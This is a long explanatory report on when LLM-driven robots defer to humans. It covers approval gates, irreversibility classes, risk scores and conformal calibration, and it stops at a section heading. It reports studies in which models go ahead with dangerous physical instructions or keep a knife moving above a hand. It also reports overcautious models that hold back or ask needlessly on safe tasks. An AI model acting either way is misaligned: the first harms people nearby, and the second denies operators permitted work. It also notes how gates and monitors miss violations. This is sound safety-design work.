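# Human approval of high-risk robot actions: when to ask, whom to ask, and what asking costs

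## What it means for a robot to defer to a human

Most robots run software that engineers tailored to one machine and one kind of job. Since 2026, a growing number also take commands from a software agent, a program built around a large language model that plans steps and issues instructions. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) compares the robot to the tools language models already use, such as calculators and web search. The intelligence runs in the cloud, and the robot may need only a software update. The agent may take its orders from another agent, so several programs can separate the person who set the goal from the robot that acts on it.

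Deferral brings a person back in before the arm moves. The robot holds a proposed action until a human has decided on it.

In a hypothetical hospital, the pharmacy lead sponsors a scheduling agent that plans the medicine rounds. The scheduling agent instructs a fleet planner, a second program that divides work among the hospital's robots. The fleet planner commands a ward robot with a locked medicine drawer. At a bedside, the robot reads the patient's wristband, which does not match the order. A nurse asks the robot to open the drawer.

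The hospital is the principal, the organisation on whose behalf the agents act and from which their authority comes. The pharmacy lead is the sponsor, the named human who answers for the scheduling agent. Authority passes from the pharmacy lead to the scheduling agent, then to the fleet planner, then to the robot. Each grant is a hop, and together the hops form the delegation chain. The patient is an affected person, someone whose body, property or space the action touches. An operator, a human on duty who watches or assists robots, may or may not be the sponsor. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, separate these roles because the presence of a person with a takeover button does not prove that anyone has effective control. The nurse is outside the delegation chain but is the only person present who can examine the patient.

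### Deferral and its neighbours

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts a robot's responses into six types. The robot can proceed, refuse because the goal itself is harmful, clarify by asking for missing information, constrain the task with explicit safety conditions, recover from a failure by itself, or escalate because safe handling needs a human. Refusal in this sense doesn't fit the hospital case, since bringing a patient medicine is a good goal. Deferral overlaps with clarifying and escalating, but it also covers a lack of authority, which the paper's definition of escalation leaves out because it is based on what the robot is capable of. The hospital robot can open the drawer, but it lacks the authority to do so for a patient whose wristband doesn't match.

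In deferral, the robot proposes an action, a human decides, and the robot carries out the decision. An emergency stop halts the motion but doesn't settle the question of the drawer. In remote driving, a person elsewhere controls the robot's movements, so the robot has no proposal to submit. In remote advice, which robotaxi companies call remote assistance, a person supplies a fact or a hint, but the robot's software decides.

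The closest published concept to deferral is the "Escalate" operation in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026). Escalate suspends the agent, registers the pending decision with a higher authority, and resumes the agent only when that authority responds. But the higher authority may be another agent or an automated workflow. If the fleet planner asked the scheduling agent about the wristband and got a yes, that would count as escalation under this architecture but not as deferral, because no human made the decision.

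Current models choose among these responses only moderately well. Cui and colleagues built 1,632 test decisions from generated video scenes. The best model overall, Claude Opus 5.5, picked the right kind of response about 72% of the time. Its score fell to 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences once it also had to identify the risk and propose a workable next step. Its mistakes leaned towards caution. On single images where proceeding was correct, it chose something else 49.2% of the time; where the scene called for refusal, a question or a safeguard, it went ahead anyway in 4.6% of cases. Those figures are a rough guide to two errors that any deferring robot can make: needless deferral, asking about an action that was safe and authorised, and missed deferral, acting alone when it should have asked a human. (Only rough, because the first figure also counts wrong refusals and unnecessary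 safety conditions.)

Training a model not to proceed wrongly can make it too cautious. After Cui and colleagues trained two small models on 40,000 safety examples, neither wrongly proceeded on any of the sequence tasks, but both held back in 71.9% of the sequences where they should have carried on. No robot moved in any of these tests, so they measure judgment about scenes, not execution.

### Before the act, or during it

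Discussions of human control usually distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) describes a human in the loop as an active part of the system's working cycle and a human on the loop as a supervisor who intervenes only when necessary. For a single robot action, the human in the loop approves it before the robot acts, while the human on the loop watches and may step in.

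The difference is clearest when the human does not respond. A robot with a human in the loop does not act without approval, while a robot with a human on the loop goes ahead unless someone stops it. Deferral is the in-the-loop arrangement, and it requires the robot to ask before it acts. As Zhu and Cai point out, an agent that asks after it has committed an irreversible action is only notifying someone.

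Chiodo and colleagues add a stricter test. They model the machine as a computation that can pause and consult a human, and they count a question as real only if different answers can lead to different outputs. Halting doesn't count as an output. If no question passes, they call the set-up trivial monitoring. Their example is a driver who is offered one route and can only take it or ignore it. By this test, asking a human only for a yes or no about the drawer is also trivial monitoring.

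That seems harsh for a robot. After a "no", the robot is still at the bedside with the medicine inside it and the patient still hasn't had a dose, so refusal has consequences too. But the test does suggest a better question, whose possible answers could include returning the medicine to the pharmacy or waiting while someone establishes who the patient is.

### From an order to the motors

The request for human approval has to go somewhere on the path from instruction to movement. *HODAgent* (2026), a system for controlling a humanoid robot, shows the usual path. The agent at the top interprets the instruction and picks an abstract action such as "turn left". An adapter translates that into a request the particular robot accepts. The robot executes it and reports back, but the report confirms only that the robot handled the command. The agent has to establish from later camera images or sensor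 readings whether the task succeeded. The hospital puts two agents above this path, but the lower part would look much the same.

Each layer runs at its own speed. In Figure's humanoid, as described in *Introducing Helix 02*, the bottom layer handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second, the layer above it sets joint targets 200 times a second, and a third layer reasons "slowly" about goals. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports that the equivalent vision-and-language layer in the earlier Helix ran 7 to 9 times a second. In *HALO* (2026), a route planner runs once at the start of each episode, a tactical layer issues motion commands twice a second, and a whole-body controller tracks them 50 times a second.

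General-purpose language models are even slower. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while a language model without extended reasoning issues 0.2 to 0.4. It also found that models mostly fail when they control the joints directly and do much better when they steer a pretrained controller.

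A person might answer in seconds or in hours. Suppose the answer takes one minute:

| Layer | Time per cycle | Cycles during a one-minute wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balance and contact (Figure) | 1 ms | 60,000 |
| Joint targets (Figure) | 5 ms | 12,000 |
| Whole-body tracking (*HALO*) | 20 ms | 3,000 |
| Vision and language, first Helix (*Leap-VLA*) | 110–140 ms | 420–540 |
| Tactical commands (*HALO*) | 500 ms | 120 |
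| General language model (Berman and colleagues) | 2.5–5 s | 12–24 |

The gate, the software check that allows, defers or refuses a planned action before it reaches the motors, belongs at the planning layer for two reasons. First, the fast layers have to keep the robot steady while it waits for an answer. A humanoid that froze its balance loop for 60,000 cycles would fall over. Second, a person has to be able to read what they are approving. The slow layer of the first Helix passed its output to the fast one as a single fixed-length list of numbers, which nobody could sensibly approve. A statement such as "Open the drawer for this patient" exists only further up, at the planning layer.

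However, the plan has to be checked during the task as well as at the start. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) place three checks around the language model that plans for a robot arm. One screens the task, one screens each proposed action, and one pauses a long movement just before the gripper opens or the arm pours something. They added the last because letting go of an object may have become unsafe by the time the arm reaches that point. The ward robot's trip was likewise fine when the fleet planner sent it, and the mismatch came to light only at the bedside, so the check has to happen at the lock.

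The checks in LEASH are automatic and can only allow or reject. A rejected task ends, and a rejected movement goes back to the planner for another attempt, so no person is involved. LEASH does show that pausing at the right moment can add little time. A general-purpose model took about 20 seconds per check, and a task needed ten or more checks. With a faster model built for scoring decisions, the average simulated task went from 245 to 249 seconds. One human answer arriving after a minute would add about a quarter to a task of that length, which is a good argument for letting software do the routine checks and asking a person only in the few cases that need one.

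### What a physical setting changes

Much of the thinking about approval comes from work on software agents, where waiting is easy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking a human to confirm irreversible actions such as deleting files or making purchases. During a long task, the agent can pause, notify someone by email and resume once they approve, since a half-finished purchase order can usually wait a few hours.

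A robot's surroundings keep changing while it waits for an answer. As Yang, Tu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboMATCH*, a chatbot's user can wait for the model to finish reasoning, but a robot has to keep responding to motion, contact and change. When they let GPT-6 Astra control a robot directly, calls to the model took up more than 90% of the task time, and waiting for a human's approval would add to that. Zhu and colleagues built sudden changes into their tests. In one task, a cat jumps into the laundry basket while the arm is lifting a dumbbell towards it. In another, a hand entered the basket meant for a knife, and Gemini 4 Argon kept the knife moving above the hand. An approval given ten seconds earlier would have been based on a scene that no longer existed. At the hospital, the nurse may have been called away or the patient may have left the bed by the time an answer comes.

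Physical effects can also be permanent. Zhu and Cai observe that restoring a saved copy of a computer's state has no general physical equivalent. The robot can close the drawer again, but it can't take back a wrong tablet that a patient has swallowed. An irreversibility class, which grades how far an effect can be undone, must therefore cover more than the robot's own movement.

A robot's actions can also affect people who never agreed to them. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, warn of immediate and irreversible injury to passers-by and of unclear liability afterwards. Neither the hospital's patient nor the visitor at the next bed commissioned the scheduling agent. Zhu and Cai argue that such people need their own ways to be notified, object and get redress, because the principal's approval doesn't count as theirs.

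Making robots more cautious around people is a poor substitute for having them ask. Zhu and colleagues gave a physical robot arm two tasks involving a person's hand: moving a cleaver around it and passing it a small knife. Four of the leading models they tested completed neither task safely, and in many trials the arm never began the required movement. The evidence is weak because each task was run only once in each set-up, but this is how one would expect a system to behave if it detects a risk and has nobody to ask.

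### How settled the practice is

Zhu and Cai, who surveyed work up to 31 August 2026, describe escalation from agents to humans as a pattern and not yet a settled protocol. They found no general specification for recruiting, paying, prioritising and verifying human work across institutions. Some parts of such a protocol exist. The Model Context Protocol, which connects AI applications to outside tools, lets a tool's server request structured input from the user, who can provide it or reject or cancel the request. Agent2Agent, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, has an "input-required" state from which a task can continue under the same identifier. Either could carry the ward robot's question. Neither guarantees that one agent has understood another's intent, or that a task marked complete produced the result the principal wanted.

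Proposals for the missing part have begun to appear. *A2H* (2026) lets an agent choose whether to continue, halt or request a human, and each request includes the reason, the context and the input needed. In August 2026, Anthropic previewed a common interface between agents and physical devices, but safety evaluations and best practices were still to be developed.

There is some evidence that a gate can enforce an approval requirement. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a robot control system with an approval gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, and without the gate every such request went through. But a random number generator supplied the approvals, so the experiment did not test whether a human approver, such as a tired pharmacist, would make the right decision.

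The builder of the invented hospital's robot would also find few working precedents in care. Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo (2027), in *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics*, reviewed 93 remote-care systems, 16 of them with a robot body. Twenty-two systems could prepare, trigger or carry out a care action, with or without a human's authorisation, and none of those had reached sustained use. The four systems that had reached it only analysed, alerted or recommended. Ragusa and colleagues caution that this pattern describes the field and doesn't show that autonomy held the other systems back.

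Nor will the robot start deferring by itself once it is clever enough. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that a system may detect high uncertainty and carry on regardless, particularly if nobody has built in an explicit mechanism for handing the decision over. Building one means settling these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Which actions need a human decision at all?
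2. For the rest, how unsure must the robot be before it asks?
3. Which human is accountable for the action?
4. How does the question travel back along the delegation chain to that person, and who comes next if there is no reply?
5. What posture and behaviour, or hold state, keeps everyone safe while the robot waits?
6. How long is the time budget, the period before waiting becomes unsafe or the answer useless, and what happens when it runs out?
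7. How should the robot put the question so that the person actually thinks about it, on the fortieth request of a shift as well as the first?

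## Choosing the actions that need a human decision

On one medicine round a ward robot makes hundreds of small movements, and nobody could approve them all. The designer has to decide beforehand which ones make the robot stop and ask. That trigger can depend on what an action would do, for instance whether anyone could undo it. It can also depend on what the robot doesn't know, such as who is lying in the bed. (The robot's statistical confidence in its own choice is another possible trigger, with measurement problems of its own.)

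Of three designs from 2026, one uses a table of classes to choose the actions that need a human decision, one uses a weighted score, and one uses an ordered list of rules. They produce different results for the drawer at the bedside, where the wristband doesn't match the order.

### Irreversibility classes

*HDP-P* (2026) is a proposed specification from the security vendor Helixar Labs for authorising the actions of robots, vehicles and surgical machines. It is at version 0.1 and is not an established standard. It grades every physical action from 0 to 3.

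| Class | Effect | Examples in the specification | Authorisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Fully reversible | Reading a sensor, holding position | A standard token |
| 1 | Reversible with effort | Picking up and placing an object, opening a door | A token covering this robot and action, plus a log entry |
| 2 | Irreversible under normal conditions | Cutting material, dispensing fluid | As class 1, plus a human's confirmation before the robot acts |
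| 3 | Irreversible and potentially harmful | Surgical incision, high-force contact with living tissue | Forbidden unless the token expressly allows it and two humans confirm |

The token is a signed digital permission that a human issues in advance. For classes 0 and 1, the token is enough, so the robot doesn't ask anyone before acting. Class 2 needs new approval from the human who signed the token, and class 3 needs a second authorised human to confirm independently. If no answer comes, the robot makes a safe stop.

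HDP-P requires the planning software to grade each action against the real surroundings rather than a simulation. That is sensible, because the same movement can belong in different classes. In one example, a factory arm is about to move at speed towards a bay where people are standing. Helixar Labs puts this in class 2 because of the people, but by the specification's own definitions, a fast arm hitting a worker looks more like class 3. If the grade is debatable in a worked example, a planner grading actions in real time will get some wrong.

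A second difficulty is that an action's class depends on where the designer decides the action ends. Opening the drawer resembles opening a door, which is class 1, so the robot would log the action and open it. But if the designer defines the same motor movements as "give this patient this tablet", the action is class 3 and needs two people, because nobody can take back a swallowed tablet and the wrong one may do harm.

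The longer definition is safer because the harm comes from the tablet, not the drawer. But it puts every dose on the round into class 3, because a correct tablet is just as hard to take back as a wrong one. Two people would have to confirm each dose, and the classes still wouldn't separate the one patient whose wristband doesn't match from the forty whose do.

Helixar Labs leaves open whether the specification should define the classes itself or leave that to separate profiles for surgery, factories and vehicles. Ranking hazards seems easier than setting the boundaries between classes. In *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), two language models scored 41 household hazards for severity from 1 to 10, and the two rankings correlated at 0.94. Three human judges then compared 30 pairs of hazards, and their majority agreed with the models' order in 93.3% of them. These results are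 encouraging for grading a long list of actions, but they don't settle where on the list human approval should begin.

### A score that adds up the reasons

A score can take in more than irreversibility. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, starts from the worry that a person's consent loses its meaning as robots hand a task along. (Consent here is the affected person's agreement, which is separate from the authority that comes down from the principal.) The proposed score is a weighted sum of four inputs, each between 0 and 1. With the weights from the paper's hospital example, it is:

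score = 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × age of consent + 0.2 × chain depth + 0.2 × ambiguity

Age is the time since the person agreed, divided by a maximum of eight hours. Depth is the number of delegation steps, divided by a maximum of five. If the score passes 0.45, the system has to ask a human again.

In the worked example, a patient agrees to "daily care assistance" from a robot nurse. The robot nurse delegates to a pharmacy robot, which delegates to a bedside robot. Three hours after the patient agreed, the bedside robot is about to give an oral medicine. For comparison, Haklidir also scores a robot moving a pillow.

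| Input (weight) | Medicine | Adds | Pillow | Adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irreversibility (0.4) | 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.1 | 0.040 |
| Age of consent (0.2) | 3 of 8 hours = 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| Chain depth (0.2) | 3 of 5 steps = 0.6 | 0.120 | 2 of 5 steps = 0.4 | 0.080 |
| Ambiguity (0.2) | 0.3 | 0.060 | 0.1 | 0.020 |
| **Score** | | **0.495** | | **0.215** |

Of the two, only the medicine needs a new question. The pillow's shorter chain and clearer instruction don't account for the difference, because with the medicine's chain and ambiguity, the pillow would still score 0.295, well below the threshold.

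The medicine result is much less robust. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot would give the medicine without asking. Even at 0.45, it would ask only if the patient had consented more than 72 minutes earlier. Irreversibility, depth and ambiguity together add 0.42, and the age of the consent takes 72 minutes to add the remaining 0.03. A robot that arrived an hour after the patient agreed would give the same tablet without asking. Haklidir says that the weights and threshold need calibrating, and suggests starting from the judgments of regulators, clinicians and operators, then updating on logged cases.

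Because the score is a sum, a good value on one input can offset a bad value on another, a deeper problem that calibration wouldn't fix. Haklidir calls an action irreversible from 0.7 upwards. An action just below that, at 0.69, with perfectly clear consent given seconds ago and a single delegation step, scores 0.276 + 0.04 = 0.316, so the robot goes ahead. Raising irreversibility to its maximum of 1 brings the score to only 0.44. On the score alone, a robot could make a surgical incision without asking again, provided somebody had just clearly agreed to it.

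Haklidir adds a hard rule that any action in the irreversible tier needs fresh, direct consent from a human, whatever the score. A clear agreement from a moment ago could count as consent, but the score's inputs are estimates. If the software has underrated the ambiguity of what the patient said, nobody can correct the mistake after the cut.

The rule makes the irreversibility grade matter more than the rest of the formula, and some of the grades are odd. Discarding items is in the irreversible tier, while giving non-critical medicine is in the tier below. A kitchen robot would therefore always need approval to throw out expired yoghurt, but a bedside robot might not need it to give someone a pill. Yet elsewhere the same paper lists administered medicine among the things nobody can recover. If the pill were graded 0.7 instead of 0.6, the robot would need approval regardless of the rest of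 the formula.

The sum can also be too high. Age, depth and ambiguity can together add 0.6, so moving a pillow on a vague, eight-hour-old instruction at the end of a five-step chain scores 0.64, even though deferring to a human would usually be needless.

In the drawer example, suppose the order is two hours old, has come down three hops, and names the drug and patient precisely, so its ambiguity is only 0.1. The score is 0.24 + 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.43, and the drawer opens. The score doesn't include the wristband mismatch. A designer could count the mismatch as maximum ambiguity, which would raise the score to 0.61, but the order's wording is clear even though the person in the bed may not be the patient it names.

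In Haklidir's medicine case, the system keeps a list of the actions the patient agreed to, and giving medicine isn't on it. Checking that list is simpler than calculating the score, and is enough on its own to flag the action.

Multiplying the inputs instead of adding them doesn't solve the problem either. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu et al., 2026) rates severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and counts an action as unsafe when their product is at least 9. A moderate harm of moderate likelihood meets that threshold (3 × 3), but the gravest harm at the lowest likelihood scores only 5. The benchmark uses the threshold to label test cases, and it discards hazardous cases that score below 9 instead of labeling them safe. A builder who used the same threshold to decide when a robot must ask for approval would be treating those cases as safe.

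### Rules that look for missing facts

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a gate that can authorise, defer or reject a command. In the first stage, a language model looks for hazards in the command, then in the surroundings, then in what the system knows about the person served. At each level it considers physical, psychological and operational hazards, as well as consequential ones, where the action succeeds but leaves something dangerous behind. For each hazard it records how severe it is, whether anything can prevent it and how certain the identification is. It also lists missing facts, marks the critical ones and is instructed not to assume that an unknown is safe.

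Next, the software matches each hazard to a template in a library that people have written. A template holds the conditions that prevent the hazard. After that, ordinary code takes over and applies these rules in order, stopping at the first that fits:

1. **Reject** if a severe hazard can't be prevented, as when someone orders the robot to throw a knife at a person.
2. **Defer** if there is a severe hazard and the system doesn't know whether anything can prevent it.
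3. **Defer** if a hazard has no template in the library.
4. **Defer** if a critical fact is missing.
5. **Defer** if a hazard of critical severity matches a template but the model was unsure it had identified it correctly.
6. **Authorise** otherwise.

No factor can offset another, so a missing critical fact stops the action even if the order is fresh, short and clear. The gate also reports which rule fired and why, so the person gets a specific question. It checks for rejection first, so the robot never asks a human to approve a severe hazard that nothing can prevent. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) describes a similar choice between executing, clarifying and rejecting, also made before planning starts, so that the reason for a rejection is explicit.

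Rule 4 should apply to the drawer. The nurse asks the robot to open it, the wristband reading is part of the scene, and the patient's identity is a critical missing fact. The robot then asks who the patient is, rather than asking only for a yes or no.

The answer doesn't authorise anything by itself. The system reruns its analysis with the new fact, and the gate determines whether the action can go ahead. A builder who wanted deferral in the strict sense, where a human decides on the action, would have to add that step. Rule 3 is a harder problem, because no answer can satisfy it until somebody writes a new template. If the hospital's safety library had no template for giving medicine to the wrong patient, the gate would ask the nurse at the bedside to add one.

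SafeGate examines a command when it arrives, but the morning's order arrived before anyone had read the wristband, so the gate could only attach a condition such as "the wristband matches before the drawer opens". SafeGate checks such conditions during the task, but when one fails, the robot halts and refuses all further actions. The builder would want that failure to send the case back through the rules, so that the robot asks a person.

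### What each extra catch costs

Obi and colleagues tested the gate on 230 written commands labelled safe, unsafe or ambiguous. They compared it with two language models simply prompted to choose among the same three responses, and with two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, that can only accept or reject a command.

| System | Safe: accepted | Safe: deferred | Unsafe: accepted | Ambiguous: deferred |
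| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 4.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 51.8% | 48.2% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 12.0% | 79.5% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | – | 26.0% | – |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | – | 39.0% | – |

SafeGate's first three figures are excellent, but the last is poor. The benchmark defines the right response to an ambiguous command as asking for more information, and SafeGate did so for 13 of 46 such commands. Obi and colleagues say that it could resolve some of the others by reasoning, but that its deferral needs further work. Their headline accuracy of 97.1% excludes the ambiguous commands.

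The option to defer on a command, rather than accept or reject it, is useful. SELP and RoboGuard, which can only accept or reject, authorised 16 and 15 respectively of the 21 commands on which SafeGate deferred. One of these commands was to bring "the bottle" from the fridge to a person in the bedroom, with its contents unspecified. No rule forbids carrying a bottle, so a system that checks only for broken rules authorises the command.

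The comparison with GPT-4o is the most useful one for a builder, because SafeGate itself runs on GPT-4o. The model alone deferred on nearly all the ambiguous commands, so it evidently detected that something was missing. SafeGate's pipeline filtered out most of those deferrals, perhaps because only unknowns marked as critical trigger a question. The same filtering removed most of the needless deferrals on safe commands. Plain GPT-4o deferred on 29 more ambiguous commands and 36 more safe ones than SafeGate.

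For a drug round, that sounds like a bargain. But the benchmark has roughly one ambiguous command for every two safe ones, and a real ward presumably has far fewer. Suppose 20 actions in 1,000 are ambiguous, the rest are safe, and the same rates hold:

| | Needless questions | Ambiguous actions caught | Ambiguous actions missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeGate | 47 | 6 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 472 | 18 | 2 |

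Each extra case caught now requires about 34 needless questions. Neither row is acceptable for medicines, because the first misses most of the cases that matter and the second would have a nurse answering the robot's questions all day.

These numbers depend on how well a model tells safe commands from ambiguous ones, as well as on how cautious it is. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked about more of the safe commands than GPT-4o and fewer of the ambiguous ones, so it did worse on both. A model that distinguishes them better could improve on both. These two models are old (GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025). On the newer test by Cui and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra chose to ask in 92% of the sequences where a fact was missing, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 89%. But Astra also held back in 26% of the sequences where it should have carried on, and Claude in 42%. The tests differ too much for a direct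 comparison, but the newer models still hold back needlessly.

Another way to improve the trade-off is to weigh a missing fact by the consequences of the action. A robot that doesn't know who is in the bed can still straighten the pillow, but it shouldn't open the medicine drawer. How readily the robot asks would depend on the action's irreversibility class, and whether it asks in a given case would depend on the missing fact. SafeGate does part of this by marking some unknowns as critical, but it uses the language model to choose them. For a known list of medicines and procedures, the hospital could specify the critical unknowns in advance.

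### Whether current models recognise the danger

All of these designs need something to detect the hazard. Evidence from 2026 indicates that the agent commanding the robot doesn't do this reliably. If it did, a separate gate would add little.

In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models control of a real two-armed robot and four unsafe instructions, with 20 trials of each. One instruction was to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused in most trials. The other instructions were to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver into a toaster and a lithium power bank into a pot of water. No model refused any of these more than once in 20 trials, although the models could have declined by using a tool for giving up with a stated reason.

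The models' safety training plausibly carries over to violence against something that looks human, and much less to fire and chemistry. If so, it would also carry over poorly to medicines, because opening a drawer for the wrong patient doesn't look violent.

This contrasts sharply with Cui and colleagues' results. When asked to choose a type of response to a scene, Opus 5.5 never chose to proceed with a harmful goal, and Astra did so in about 1% of cases or fewer. When given a robot to operate and an instruction to follow, the same two models went along with nearly everything except the doll. The scenes and hazards were different, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that a model may recognise a danger when asked about danger explicitly and miss it when carrying out a task.

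Farag and colleagues found a related gap using household scenes described in text, which ruled out visual errors as the explanation. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 99.2% of unsafe single actions. When it planned whole tasks in scenes averaging a dozen hazards, it completed 78.2% of the tasks safely, and every other model stayed below 65%. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern across 23 models. The best planner failed to find a workable plan for only 0.4% of tasks, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. A typical mistake was putting a knife on the table when the instruction had mentioned a child nearby. Both studies used models that are now about a year old, so the percentages have probably improved. These results support checking each step separately, because judging one proposed action is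 easier than keeping a long plan safe.

The check must consider the instruction and the scene together. In one example from Lu and colleagues, a robot may safely light a candle on a coffee table, but not light it and put it on the windowsill beside the curtains. Both instructions sound harmless and come with the same picture. Thirteen models, mostly from 2025, judged both instructions correctly in an average of 24.1% of such pairs. They mostly approved both. The same problem arises on the ward, where neither an order to open a drawer nor a patient in a bed is alarming by itself.

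Models also have to detect when only a human can help. Cui and colleagues included 53 such sequences, such as one in which a robot tries three ways of opening a locked autoclave (a steam steriliser) and fails. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each chose wrongly in five of the 53. Qwen3.5-35B, a smaller open model, chose to resolve the problem without help in 84.9% of them, which is a concern for anyone planning to save money by running a small model on the robot. Opus also called for a human in 22.2% of the sequences where the robot could have recovered alone.

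A model can correctly call for help and still give the wrong reason. When they rightly called for a human, Opus misidentified the danger in about 21% of cases and Astra in 29%. A nurse asked about the wrong problem may well approve the wrong action. This is another reason to build the question from checked facts, such as the two names that don't match, and not only from the model's explanation of why it stopped.

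### Why the gate sits outside the agent

If a builder writes all these rules into the agent's instructions, the same model plans the task, assesses whether the plan needs approval and determines whether to follow that assessment. An instruction hidden in a document or a camera image could affect all three steps.

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin and colleagues describe a system in which the agent can only propose actions. Each of the robot's skills, such as grasping, has a declaration that lists the permissions it needs, its risk level, whether the robot can reverse it and where it may run. A layer between the agent and the motors, which is the agent's only software route to them, checks each request against the declaration and then against the current rules. It can allow the request, deny it, change it (for example, by lowering the speed or force) or pass it to a human. While the robot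 moves, a monitor watches for new violations.

This arrangement lets a safety officer read and edit the rules without changing the model. The same robot can also work under loose rules in a simulator and strict ones on a ward. Every command passes through the gate, but the gate can stop only the commands its rules describe.

Qin and colleagues tested the layer in 1,000 simulated trials, half of them with an unauthorised request. It stopped 96.2% of those requests, compared with 59.5% for a fixed set of checks that ignored context such as forbidden zones. Without the human-approval step, it stopped about 79%, because high-risk requests in spaces shared with people went through unapproved. The approvals were simulated, so this result shows the effect of requiring approval, not how well people judge requests. The layer never blocked a legitimate request, but the simulation clearly separated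 permitted actions from forbidden ones, and the researchers expect false rejections in real use.

The monitor was weaker at detecting violations during movement, catching 61.3% overall and only 24.8% of the cases where a person came too close. These numbers mostly reflect the settings. The researchers gave the monitor a fixed chance of noticing a violation in each environment, averaging 60%, and it responded to nearby people only under the rules for shared spaces. Setting sensitivity to maximum raised overall detection to 96.4%, though the researchers expect it would also cause more false alarms. We therefore can't use the experiment to predict how often a real robot would notice a hand in its way. But two comparison systems without a monitor stopped just as many unauthorised requests beforehand and caught no violations during movement, which suggests that a robot still needs watching after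 someone has approved an action.

The checks are fast enough to run on every action. They took less than a microsecond in the simulation, and Qin and colleagues estimate that passing messages on a real robot would add at most half a millisecond.

How much a gate helps also depends on the planner behind it. *SAGE* (2026) uses a checker without a language model to catch impossible steps, such as putting an object into a closed container, before the robot tries them. With a planner that had no safeguards of its own, the checker raised the rate of successful steps by 10.7 percentage points. With more structured planners, the gains were smaller and could have been due to chance. These results concern failed steps, not injuries, but a gate for dangerous actions may well also help most with the weakest planner in the fleet.

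The gate can only check actions that the robot puts into a distinct request, such as "open drawer 3 for this patient". Some robots instead run a learned policy that turns camera images directly into movement. For those, Qin and colleagues suggest limits on speed or working area. Such limits protect the people nearby, but they can't prevent the robot from giving out the wrong tablet, because it can open a drawer for the wrong patient while staying within them. A robot that handles medicines therefore needs a planning layer that produces a request for each action before the robot carries it out.

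## Measuring when the robot is too unsure to act alone

A rule can make the robot ask about a mismatched wristband because a designer anticipated that problem. Other uncertain cases, such as a smudged label or an instruction with two plausible readings, fit no rule. For those, the robot needs to measure its own uncertainty and ask when it exceeds a cutoff.

The confidence a model reports is the obvious measure of its uncertainty, but it can be worthless. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, had six small open models diagnose why a simulated robot arm had failed. On failed grasps, one model always rated its confidence at 50 out of 100. Another always rated it at 100, even when its answer was "cannot be determined". The first model chose "cannot be determined" for every failed grasp when that option was listed last, but for 6% or fewer when it was listed first.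 Larger models may report their confidence more reliably, but a builder would have to test that.

Most research since 2023 therefore tests a model's scores on cases where the right answer is known and sets the cutoff from the results.

### KnowNo's calibration rule

Much of this work starts from KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built for robots that plan with a language model. The model reads an instruction and a text description of the scene, then writes four candidate next steps. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and its probabilities for the five letters become the scores. (Scoring the sentences themselves works badly, because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.)

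A statistical method called conformal prediction turns the scores into a set of steps that might be right:

1. Collect N calibration cases of the kind the robot will meet, and have a person mark the right step in each.
2. Give each case an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right step.
3. Choose an error allowance ε. Sort the error scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the cutoff.
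4. In a new situation, keep every step whose probability is at least 1 minus the cutoff. If exactly one step remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

With 99 calibration cases and a 10% error allowance, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every step with a probability of at least 0.3. At the bedside, the model might give 0.5 to opening the drawer and 0.35 to returning the medicine to the pharmacy. Both steps remain, so the robot asks the nurse to choose. If the model gave 0.75 to opening the drawer and 0.15 to returning the medicine, the robot would open the drawer without asking.

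If the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right step.

All of this works even with a poor model. Such a model assigns low probabilities to the right steps, which raises the cutoff, enlarges the sets and makes the robot ask more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, the share of tasks in which the robot asked a question rose from 67% to 86%. The planner still chose correctly 87% of the time, against a target of 85%.

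For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each calibration task by its worst step, so the allowance covers the whole task.

### What the guarantee leaves out

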